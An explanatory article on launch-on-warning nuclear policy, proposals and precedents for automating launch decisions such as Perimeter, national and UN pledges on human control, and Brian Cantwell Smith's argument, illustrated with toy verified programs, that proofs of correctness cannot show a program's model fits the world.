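# Automated launch on warning and whether verified software can prevent accidental nuclear war

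## What are launch on warning and a proof of correctness?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Military planners value the option because an enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left the ground. But the warning system may report an attack that is not happening. Such a false alarm could lead to an accidental nuclear war, which is a war that starts from a false warning, a technical fault or an operating error and that no leader would have chosen knowing the facts.

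Computers process the sensor data, and there is so little time to act on the results that some people have proposed letting computers do that too. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) discussed these proposals in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Budapest. He asked whether a catastrophic accident would be impossible if one could prove the programs of an automatic launch-on-warning system correct. He concluded that it would still be possible, because such a proof compares a program with a formal description of what the program should do, but does not compare either one with the world.

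### How long a country waits

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Alan Borning, 1987) places launch on warning on a spectrum of retaliation policies, ordered by how long a country waits once it believes that an attack is imminent or under way. A country that rides out an attack absorbs the nuclear strike and retaliates only after confirming that it took place. Under launch on impact, a country fires once it has indications that at least one warhead has detonated. Under launch on warning, it fires on sensor evidence alone.

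Authors use the term "launch under attack" for different points on this spectrum. Some treat it as a synonym for launch on warning. Others reserve it for a policy of launching only with more confidence that the attack is real, but they disagree about where the extra confidence should come from. If it comes from reports of explosions, launch under attack is the same as launch on impact. If it comes from agreement among several sensors, the missiles still leave before anything has exploded, so the policy is launch on warning. American officials generally prefer the term "launch under attack", which sounds milder than "launch on warning".

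A newer proposal, "decide under attack", is meant to separate the order from the launch. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue for it in *Prove It Before You Use It*. The idea comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, which he could cancel if the warning proved false. The forces would carry out the order even if he were killed or cut off.

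### Why silos and command posts invite it

Missile silos and command posts cannot move, and an attacker knows where they are. Thick concrete protected them reasonably well while missiles were inaccurate, but accuracy improved quickly. According to Borning, the American Titan II had a reported accuracy of 1,300 metres, meaning that half of its warheads would land within that distance of the target. The figure was 280 metres for one version of the later Minuteman III and about 30 metres for the Pershing II, which the United States based in Europe in the 1980s. Planners in Washington and Moscow began to worry that a surprise attack could destroy most of a land-based force in its silos. Under launch on warning, a country would fire its missiles before the attacking warheads arrived, so the warheads would hit empty silos.

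The alternatives to launch on warning were expensive. Virginia Schaefer, an opponent of the policy, describes two that the Pentagon considered in the same years in *‘Launch On Warning’* (1981): shooting down the incoming warheads, and shuttling the new MX missile among many shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to hit. When the Reagan administration gave up on the shelters and proposed to put the MX into old Minuteman silos, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey told senators in 1983 that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". Both men refused to say whether the country was therefore moving towards launch under attack.

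The case for the option rests on deterrence. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that if the United States can launch its silo missiles promptly, an adversary can never be sure of destroying them first, and an attack on the silos might miss the missiles and provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Decades earlier, General Ellis of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had similarly told Congress that the enemy could not be certain the option would go unused and had to plan for it. On this reasoning, being able to launch on warning helps a government deter an attack, whether or not it would ever do so.

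How much a state gains from launch on warning depends on what other nuclear forces it has. Accurate missiles do not threaten submarines at sea or bombers in the air, so an attacker who destroyed every American missile silo would still face most of the American arsenal. Schaefer quotes Paul Warnke, a former director of the US arms control agency, who saw no advantage for anyone in trying to destroy less than a third of the force. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. The vulnerability of silos is a stronger argument for launch on warning when a state keeps most of its warheads on land, as the Soviet Union did. A 1979 RAND report, from inside the defence establishment, also objected that the policy would let Moscow decide when the United States used its land-based missiles.

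### From the satellite to the missile crew

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, computers, communications, people and procedures through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or prevent it. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara (2026) told a House subcommittee that the American network has more than 150 systems and is meant to let the president and senior leaders detect nuclear threats, make decisions and direct the forces.

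Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the heat of the missiles' engines seconds after launch. Computers on the ground turn the raw data into a usable report within minutes. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then detect the missiles themselves, about halfway through the roughly 30-minute flight from Russia to the United States. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so whatever fools an infrared detector will not usually fool a radar. American procedure has therefore required both kinds to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Waiting for the radar takes time, and at least one serious proposal for launch under attack, by the physicist Richard Garwin, would have relied on redundant infrared satellites instead.

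The reports go to a warning centre. In the United States of the 1980s, this was NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Borning describes three levels of telephone conference that could follow. A Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. A Threat Assessment Conference brought together the senior duty officers of NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one when Borning wrote. Today, according to Falcone and colleagues, a warning rated "medium or high confidence" goes to the White House, where the president and his advisers meet, hear the options and decide.

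If the president orders a launch, the order is sent as a code to officers in underground launch centres. Schaefer describes the procedure for Minuteman crews around 1980. They took codes and keys out of strong boxes and compared the codes with those in the order. If the codes matched, two pairs of officers had to turn their keys within a few seconds of one another. Planners have allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence. The decision time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which an order can still take effect, and a delay in any earlier step shortens it.

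People further along this chain see less of the original evidence. The sensor operator may have the raw data, while the president hears a summary and the missile crew gets only a code. The crew therefore can't tell whether a genuine order is based on a real attack or a false alarm.

### False warning, missing authority, faulty equipment

Discussions of accidental launch often run together three failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

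In a launch on a false warning, the leader authorized to order a launch does so, and the crew properly obeys. Everything after the original mistake works as designed. In an unauthorized launch, somebody fires without a valid order, for instance a crew acting on its own or an intruder with stolen codes. In a launch through a technical fault, the equipment fires without anyone giving an order, for instance because a missile's receiver registers electrical noise as a command.

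Electronic locks protect well against stray signals and fairly well against intruders. Garwin, whose argument Borning quotes at length, pointed to permissive action links, which keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code, and calculated how likely a stray signal would be to match a 20-digit code. A random signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching. If a thousand such signals arrived every minute, or about 526 million a year, the chance of a launch in that year would be roughly five in a trillion. Garwin concluded that launch under attack seemed to add no hazard of unauthorized or accidental launch. Borning accepted the calculation but called it "most misleading" because it leaves out other things that might go wrong. The most important of these is a false warning. A lock would not prevent a launch in that case, because the president would supply the correct code.

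A hardware fault can lead to a launch on false warning rather than a technical launch. In June 1980, a chip failed in a NORAD communications computer, which began reporting random numbers of incoming missiles. The computer could not fire weapons, so any launch in response would have been a launch on false warning. This distinction holds only while people decide whether to launch after a warning. If one automatic system both assesses the evidence and gives the order, an error in its assessment is also an error in firing, because no leader makes a separate decision.

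### Machines that detect, advise or fire

Launch on warning is a policy on what evidence is enough for a launch. It is separate from automation, which is the extent to which machines carry out the steps between evidence and launch. A government can adopt the policy and still leave every decision to people.

Existing American early-warning systems are at the lower end of automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes them as semi-automated tools for detecting and tracking possible missile launches. Operators still have to work out what the tracks mean.

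A machine that advises also interprets the data. The armed forces were already moving toward such machines in the 1980s, because there was too much information to process manually. Engineers called the automatic merging of many streams of information into a single picture "data fusion". According to Falcone and colleagues, an operator reading a radar display judges whether a missile is there, but an algorithm that reads the display for him may report only whether an attack is in progress. He then has less information for deciding whether to believe it.

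Many people in the early 1980s took "launch on warning" to mean the most automated arrangement, in which a machine launches the missiles. Schaefer defined it as a system that would leave the decision to launch "entirely to machines", although in the version that planners most often considered, the president or his deputy could still approve or refuse the launch. She thought this veto nearly useless because nobody could reach an informed judgement in the time available. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had complained in 1969 of a "preprogrammed President". Garwin's plan came close to that. He wanted to settle the whole response in advance and leave the leadership only to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Some fifty Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed and arm in flight on a coded command.

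Whether a system only advises or in effect fires depends on how much time people have to decide, as well as on how it is built. A president with half a minute and one button formally decides, but has little chance to do anything except agree. The plaintiff's central claim in Johnson v. Secretary of Defense, a 1980s lawsuit, was that the Pentagon was already operating a launch-on-warning capability and that the time available was too short for a presidential decision, so the president's powers had in effect passed to subordinates. Smith considered the extreme case, in which computers would make the launch decision in seconds, with no time for anybody to intervene. The question of whether any state has built such a system mainly concerns Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order after the leadership had been destroyed.

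### Who keeps the option today

The United States adopted its launch-under-attack posture in 1979, according to Falcone and colleagues, and later presidents have kept it as an option. Recent official statements suggest it will remain one. In April 2026 Gebara described the land-based missiles as "the most responsive leg" of the American force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that in March Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators he planned no formal Nuclear Posture Review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy was very good. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on it in late November, so a change of posture may be under discussion out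 of public view.

The American position on automation is more explicit. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress said that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing those decisions. This position rules out a machine that fires by itself, but it still permits launch on warning, as well as software that advises, so long as a person takes part.

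Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, which President Vladimir Putin last revised in November 2024, says Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies, even if no warhead has landed. In 1983, by contrast, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov denied that the Soviet Union was adopting launch on warning, while the Pentagon reported that Soviet forces practised launching under tight time limits.

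China is changing its posture. For decades it kept a small force and planned to retaliate after an attack. Gebara now describes "a policy shift toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture" and says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon defined early warning counterstrike as the ability to launch a counterstrike on warning of a missile strike, before the enemy's first strike can detonate, which is launch on warning. In a government paper, China referred to improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". In *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the Arms Control Association compares that paper with the Pentagon's claim and judges that it does not confirm the claim.

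The American account deserves some caution because Gebara gave his in support of a budget request. Still, China's equipment is consistent with it. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of the change in doctrine than its growing number of warheads. That seems right, because a country that intends to ride out an attack needs missiles that survive and has much less use for a warning that reaches its leaders within minutes. China appears to be acquiring the means to launch on warning but has not publicly committed to using them.

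### What a proof of correctness is

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, without saying how. Smith illustrates the difference with the example of delivering milk to stores. The specification might require one delivery at each store and the shortest possible total driving distance. The program would have to give the route, street by street and turn by turn, which the specification leaves out.

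A proof of correctness is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification under stated assumptions. Computer scientists also call this program verification. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs that someone tried, a proof covers every input that the assumptions allow.

The usual way of writing down what has to be proved goes back to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published the idea in 1969. It has the form {precondition} program {postcondition}. The precondition describes the state of affairs before the program runs, and the postcondition describes what must hold afterwards. The whole line makes a claim: if the precondition is true at the start, and the program runs to its end, then the postcondition is true at the end. (That the program does reach its end needs an argument of its own, which is trivial for short programs without loops and can be hard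 for others.)

In a toy version of dual phenomenology, the satellites report *s* missiles and the radars report *r*, where *s* and *r* are whole numbers. The program should switch on an alarm only if both kinds of sensor report at least one missile.

```
{ s ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0 }
if s × r > 0 then alarm := 1 else alarm := 0
{ alarm = 1 exactly when s > 0 and r > 0 }
```

The middle line is the program, and ":=" means "set to". The two lines in braces are the specification. The proof covers both paths the program can take.

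Suppose first that *s* × *r* is greater than zero. Then neither number is zero, and since the precondition rules out negative numbers, both are positive. The program sets the alarm to 1, as the postcondition requires. Now suppose that *s* × *r* is not greater than zero. The product of two non-negative numbers cannot be negative, so the product is zero and at least one of the numbers is zero. The program sets the alarm to 0, again as the postcondition requires. These are the only two cases, so the proof covers every pair of numbers that the precondition allows.

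The precondition is doing real work here. If some fault delivered −1 from both sensors, the product would be 1 and the alarm would go on, although neither count was positive. The proof would still be valid, because it promised nothing about negative numbers. It also takes for granted that the computer multiplies correctly, which is an assumption about the machine. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 binary digits and drop whatever does not fit. On such a machine 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as zero, and the alarm would stay off. Someone who wants the proof to hold for that machine has to add an upper limit on *s* and *r* to the precondition, or write the program differently. (Testing *s* and *r* separately would avoid both problems.)

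Proofs about real software follow the same pattern but are far longer. When Smith spoke in Budapest, researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines and had published proofs for small operating systems and for compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. The Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique over the previous ten years. General Electric was also trying it, hoping to keep software bugs out of its washing machines.

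## Has any state let a machine decide to launch?

There is no public evidence that any state has given a machine the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union probably came closest with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, but an officer still held the final authority to launch. In the United States, Garwin proposed fixing the response to an attack in advance, and two writers later called for an American Dead Hand.

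The answer depends on what counts as a machine deciding. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) takes automated nuclear use to mean a computer system that, once activated, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. People would still have designed the system, set its launch conditions and turned it on, so the test is whether anyone can still refuse to launch after sensors indicate an attack.

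### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin wanted the leaders only to confirm that a massive attack was under way. About fifty missiles would then launch unarmed, and a coded command would be needed to arm them. According to Borning, the United States would have enabled the system only if its submarines had become vulnerable, presumably because with safe submarines it could retaliate without hurrying.

Garwin admitted that such a launch might happen by mistake, for example because of a false sensor reading. In that case, he wanted the warheads to be unarmed and most of the land-based force to remain in its silos.

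He also discussed two variants, one in which the missiles would leave armed but a command could disarm them, and one in which they would leave armed and nobody could change that. The version Garwin advocated is the safest of the three after a false alarm, because its warheads come down without a nuclear explosion if the arming command does not get through, while warheads that leave armed explode if a disarming command does not get through. However, an enemy who managed to block the arming command could also stop a justified retaliation.

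Borning was not reassured, because Garwin would have given up radar confirmation and relied on infrared satellites alone. Extra satellites help if one breaks, but not if something looks like a missile launch to every infrared sensor, because they would all give the same false alarm.

Borning also pointed out that the Soviet Union might see the 50 missiles coming and fire back. Soviet leaders would have had about 15 minutes after radar detected the missiles to decide what to do, and they couldn't have told from radar that the warheads were unarmed. The United States could discover that the alarm was false, withhold the arming command as Garwin's safeguard allowed, and still come under nuclear attack.

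Borning also objected that a country with a launch-on-warning policy would almost certainly activate it only in times of crisis. He took this as an admission that nobody fully trusted the warning system, which the government would then start to rely on just when it needed to be most careful. This objection applies less directly to Garwin, who made the system's use conditional on the vulnerability of submarines rather than on a crisis. More generally, Borning complained that advocates of launch on warning paid little attention to the problems of very complex systems, short reaction times and unanticipated events. His main example was Garwin's calculation of how rarely a random signal would match a launch code.

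### American officials and a lawsuit

The United States could already launch on warning, and Garwin wanted a more reliable form of it. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that launch on warning was "an option we have and must maintain", and General Herres, who commanded NORAD, gave similar testimony. Borning also cites a book on the American nuclear war plan, according to which the plan had always included the option.

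Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer who had also worked for the Defense Department, testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because there was little confidence that they could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He warned that the government's public doctrine was a poor guide to how it would use its weapons. He thought the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

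Ellis defended the option and Blair worried about it, so their agreement that it existed is good evidence that it did. They disagreed about how heavily the forces depended on it, which is harder for outsiders to settle. Both described forces that were ready to act on a warning once someone gave the order, and neither claimed that a machine would make the decision.

The plaintiff in Johnson v. Secretary of Defense doubted that the president would be the one to decide to launch. He argued that the president's powers had passed to subordinates and that the secretary of defense was usurping Congress's power to declare war. The case was still pending in the federal district court in San Francisco when Borning wrote about it in 1987.

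The lawsuit's account of how the system worked is therefore a critic's allegation. Even by the plaintiff's account, power had passed to other people, not to a computer. A subordinate with a few minutes and one source of information may add little to the computer's report, but he can still refuse to launch.

### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

The Soviet Union built Perimeter for a different emergency, in which a nuclear attack had already killed or cut off the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked, step by step:

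1. Someone turned the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for evidence of a nuclear attack.
3. If the sensors detected that a nuclear weapon had exploded there, the system checked whether it still had an active communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was inactive, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

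Perimeter thus automated the transfer of authority from one group of people to another, and the official in the bunker could choose whether to use it.

Descriptions of Perimeter often make it sound more automatic than this. Schwartz and Horowitz write in their abstract that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, but in the main text they call it "semiautonomous" and place a human official at the end of the process. "Semiautonomous" is correct by their own definition. Their account of how the system worked does not support the story that a computer could fire the missiles with nobody in the bunker. That story remains a rumour until someone produces evidence that such a system went into service.

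Perimeter did nothing until its sensors had registered an explosion on Soviet soil, so it was not a launch-on-warning system either, with or without the officer. A false report of incoming missiles could not have triggered it, because there would have been no blast, tremor or radiation to detect.

Such a system might even make launch on warning less tempting. Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them before they can respond have a reason to respond early. If they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths, they can afford to wait and see whether any warheads arrive. (They would also have to believe that enough of their missiles would survive the attack.)

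Perimeter could also have gone wrong if a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident while the communications link was down. Both conditions would have been met although nobody had attacked, and the leaders might still have been alive. The official in the bunker would then have been the last safeguard, perhaps with little information beyond what the system gave him.

The Soviet Union also used a computer program, called VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. VRYAN influenced the people who could launch weapons, but it could not launch any itself. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the Soviets fed it selected data, which tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to a higher state of readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

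### The call for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones would leave a government less time to respond to a first strike. Such a strike might cripple the American command network before anyone could order retaliation, and an enemy who expected that result would have more reason to attack. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they conceded that the idea might seem unfathomable.

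An American Dead Hand could wait for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system did. It would then need sensors and communications that could survive the attack, but it would not have to act before the missiles arrived. Alternatively, it could respond before the strike reached the command network, acting on sensor reports alone. This is automated launch on warning, which Smith considered in 1985. The shortage of time is mainly an argument for this second design, but Perimeter offers no precedent for it because it waited for explosions.

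Few scholars want to automate the launch decision, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and even those who are optimistic about AI in nuclear forces usually don't advocate it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, argued in 2021 that AI could help with early warning and with finding weaknesses in a country's own command network. But they insisted on a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, because they thought accountable people had to make the moral choice.

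Other critics doubt that the machine would work. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so designers would have to train an AI system largely without real examples. A fast system might also launch a strike, which nobody could undo, before anyone noticed a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market later recovered.

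Hacking is another risk. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command network. Many of these groups used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit chose to launch a nuclear attack. Players may take more risks in a game than ministers would in reality, but the results suggest that an automated launch system would be an attractive target in a crisis. An intruder might trigger it or switch it off.

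A state can also keep the ability to retaliate without relying on a computer by delegating launch authority to other people, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Delegation risks an officer acting on his own, but it leaves the decision with someone who can notice that a report makes no sense.

### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz examined whether automation could also appeal to states by making their threats more believable. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up some of the ability to back down. The usual comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that the other driver has to swerve.

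They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions, people kept control of the launch. In others, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

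Members of the public each read only one of the two explicit threats, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. Participants in the first study also read an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the later studies because a real system might well have an override. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

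| Schwartz and Horowitz | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

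The public found the automated threat more credible and more likely to lead to an accident. The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at 38.5% under human control and 39.1% under automation, and the chance of accidental use at 26.3% and 28.2%. Yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

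Mentioning nuclear weapons had a clearer effect than automation. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. The case for automation as a bargaining tool is therefore modest, particularly among the people who would advise on a real decision. But the third study included only 117 MPs and could easily have missed a small effect.

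The experiments measure what people believe about accidents, which may differ from the actual risk. But the public had good reason to be nervous about this machine. It would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft, so a radar error during a conventional war could start a nuclear one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have trusted a government to test such a system and prove that it worked before deploying it, which is the kind of assurance that Smith questioned.

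An override would make the system safer by letting someone stop a launch after a false alarm. But the adversary would then know that the leader could still back down, so the threat would be less credible and the government would lose some of its bargaining advantage.

### What the rules forbid

No treaty specifically forbids a state from automating a nuclear launch. Governments have instead made pledges about their own conduct. Their wording varies more than the common phrase "human control" suggests.

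| Text | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| French and British statement, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | How much a person must do |
| American defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | How the president reaches a decision |
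| US–China affirmation, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis and advice |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems | What counts as control, and any means of enforcement |

Suppose an AI system interprets sensor data as an attack in progress, and a president with no other information orders a launch. A human has made the decision, which appears to be all the US–China wording requires. The French and British wording also covers what informs the decision, which certainly includes a warning. But a person could still be "involved" just by passing on a result he couldn't check. The American commitment of May 2026 likewise covers both informing and executing the decision. All of these texts permit launch on warning.

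The most ambitious text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that systems containing AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments were to explain how they would put this into practice and, if they wished, inform other states. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and this one contains no procedure for inspecting software or command posts.

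The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The governments that voted against would not accept this text as a common standard, but their votes do not show that they want machines to launch their missiles, since the United States, Britain and France had already made pledges of their own. Russia is a more worrying case, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter and the resolution mentions pledges by the other four recognised nuclear powers but none by Russia.

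Diplomacy in 2026 did little to close these gaps. The five-yearly conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without an agreed document. It was the third such failure in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference also failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. In June, governments and nongovernmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI in general. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that this was the first such gathering under UN auspices, but it was informal.

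In October, India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the US–China affirmation, this statement of principle covers the decision and leaves open what machines may do beforehand.

Armed forces already use AI in ways that are compatible with a promise that a human being will decide whether to launch. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The command uses them to analyse vast streams of data. Kimball worries that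 such use may speed up operations until people can no longer oversee the decisions properly.

According to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in command, control, communication and early-warning systems at a conference in December 2026. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference.

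## What does a correctness proof leave unproven?

A proof of correctness does not show that the specification requires the right behavior, or that it is based on an accurate description of the world. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly. Smith was mainly concerned with the description of the world, because better mathematics does not help if that description is wrong.

### Smith's argument

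Before people write a program, they have to decide which features of the world it will track. Smith calls the resulting description a model. In a model for traffic lights, for instance, every vehicle might contain plenty of metal and be able to cross the junction in a few seconds. But bicycles often fail to trigger the metal detectors under the road, and Smith once saw the lights change while a tractor was only halfway across.

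His argument has six steps:

1. A program acts on the basis of a model of the world.
2. Every model leaves things out, because a description of everything would be too complicated to use.
3. The program's actions take place in the whole world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
4. A proof of correctness relates a program to its specification, and designers write both in terms of the model.
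5. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the model fits the world.
6. So a program with a valid proof can still do something disastrous that nobody intended.

Smith does not regard step 2 as a defect. A drug-dosing system should use a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music. Every model differs from the world in countless ways, most of which don't matter. A model error is one that does, such as the missing metal in a bicycle.

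Step 3 distinguishes computers from the objects of pure mathematics. As Smith puts it, we plug computers in. They land real aircraft and control real missiles.

A program that has been proved correct could still go wrong. It will behave well if the model used in the proof matches the world in every way that matters, but the proof does not show whether the model does.

Smith illustrated the argument with a diagram that placed the model between the computer and the world. Logicians have an exact theory of the relation between the computer and the model, called model theory, and program verification grew out of it. Smith said that nobody had a theory of the relation between the model and the world. One reason he gave is that logicians developed their techniques mainly for mathematics and physics. Mathematics is about abstract structures, so the question of whether a model fits the world hardly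 comes up.

Smith therefore thought "correctness" was the wrong word, "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He proposed "relative consistency" instead, because the proof shows that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree, though both may be wrong in the same way.

### A program that factors 14 into 1 and 14

Smith gives the example of someone who wants a program that splits a number into two factors and writes this specification: given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries pairs of numbers until it finds one whose product is C, and its author proves that any pair it returns will satisfy the specification.

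Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, where the author expected 2 and 7. It returns 1 and C for any input C. The proof is still correct, since 1 × 14 is 14. The author wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself but forgot to say so.

The obvious fix is to add that neither A nor B may be 1. A program could then return −1 and −14, another useless answer that satisfies the specification. The author can rule out negative numbers too, but then a prime number such as 13 has no permitted answer, and the author has to specify what the program should do with it.

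The error here is in the specification, which doesn't express what the author wanted. The model is correct, because whole numbers behave exactly as the author supposed. A specification can differ from its author's intention even in arithmetic, where everybody can agree on the right answer.

In a weapons system it is less clear whose intention counts. Smith imagines a chain starting with a public that wants peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Further down, a computer company has to recognise six kinds of radar pattern. At the end, a technician writes a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt signal on one wire. A proof could confirm that the program does exactly what the technician was told to make it do, but whether it serves the public's wish for peace depends on every step in between.

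### A proved launch rule and a training tape

A toy launch rule shows what happens when the model is also wrong. Suppose an automatic system should fire only if the satellites and the radars each report at least N missile tracks. As in the earlier alarm program, *s* is the satellites' count and *r* is the radars' count.

```
{ s, r and N are whole numbers }
fire := 0
if s ≥ N then
    if r ≥ N then fire := 1
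{ fire = 1 exactly when s ≥ N and r ≥ N }
```

The specification uses "exactly when" rather than "only if" because a program that never fires would satisfy "fire only if both sensors report N tracks".

The proof has three cases. If *s* is below N, the program never reaches the inner test and *fire* stays at 0, as the postcondition requires. If *s* is at least N but *r* is below it, the inner test fails and *fire* again stays at 0. If both are at least N, the program sets *fire* to 1. There are no other cases, so the program is correct for all whole numbers.

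Suppose that N is 10 and that *s* and *r* both reach the program through a computer on which someone has mounted a training tape. Smith mentions a real incident in which an operator put a tape with a simulated Soviet attack on a machine that then happened to take over from the main computer. If the tape supplies 200 tracks for each sensor, the program sets *fire* to 1, as its specification requires, even though nobody has attacked. A higher threshold would not help much, because whoever made the tape wanted it to look like a full-scale attack, and a good simulation would reach any N that a real attack would reach.

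The word "attack" does not appear in the specification, which is about three numbers. What people want from the system is a different statement:

*W: the system fires only if an attack is under way.*

The proof does not establish W. To get there, one needs a further assumption:

*B: whenever s ≥ N and r ≥ N, an attack is under way.*

With B, the argument is easy. If the system fires, both numbers are at least N, so by B there is an attack. But B is a claim about satellites, radars, tapes and operators, and the training tape is a counterexample. The designers can change B to "whenever *s* ≥ N and *r* ≥ N and nobody has mounted a training tape". This is still false if a faulty chip puts random digits into the missile count, as happened at NORAD in 1980. They can exclude that as well, and every exclusion makes B more plausible, but they cannot prove that the list of exclusions is complete.

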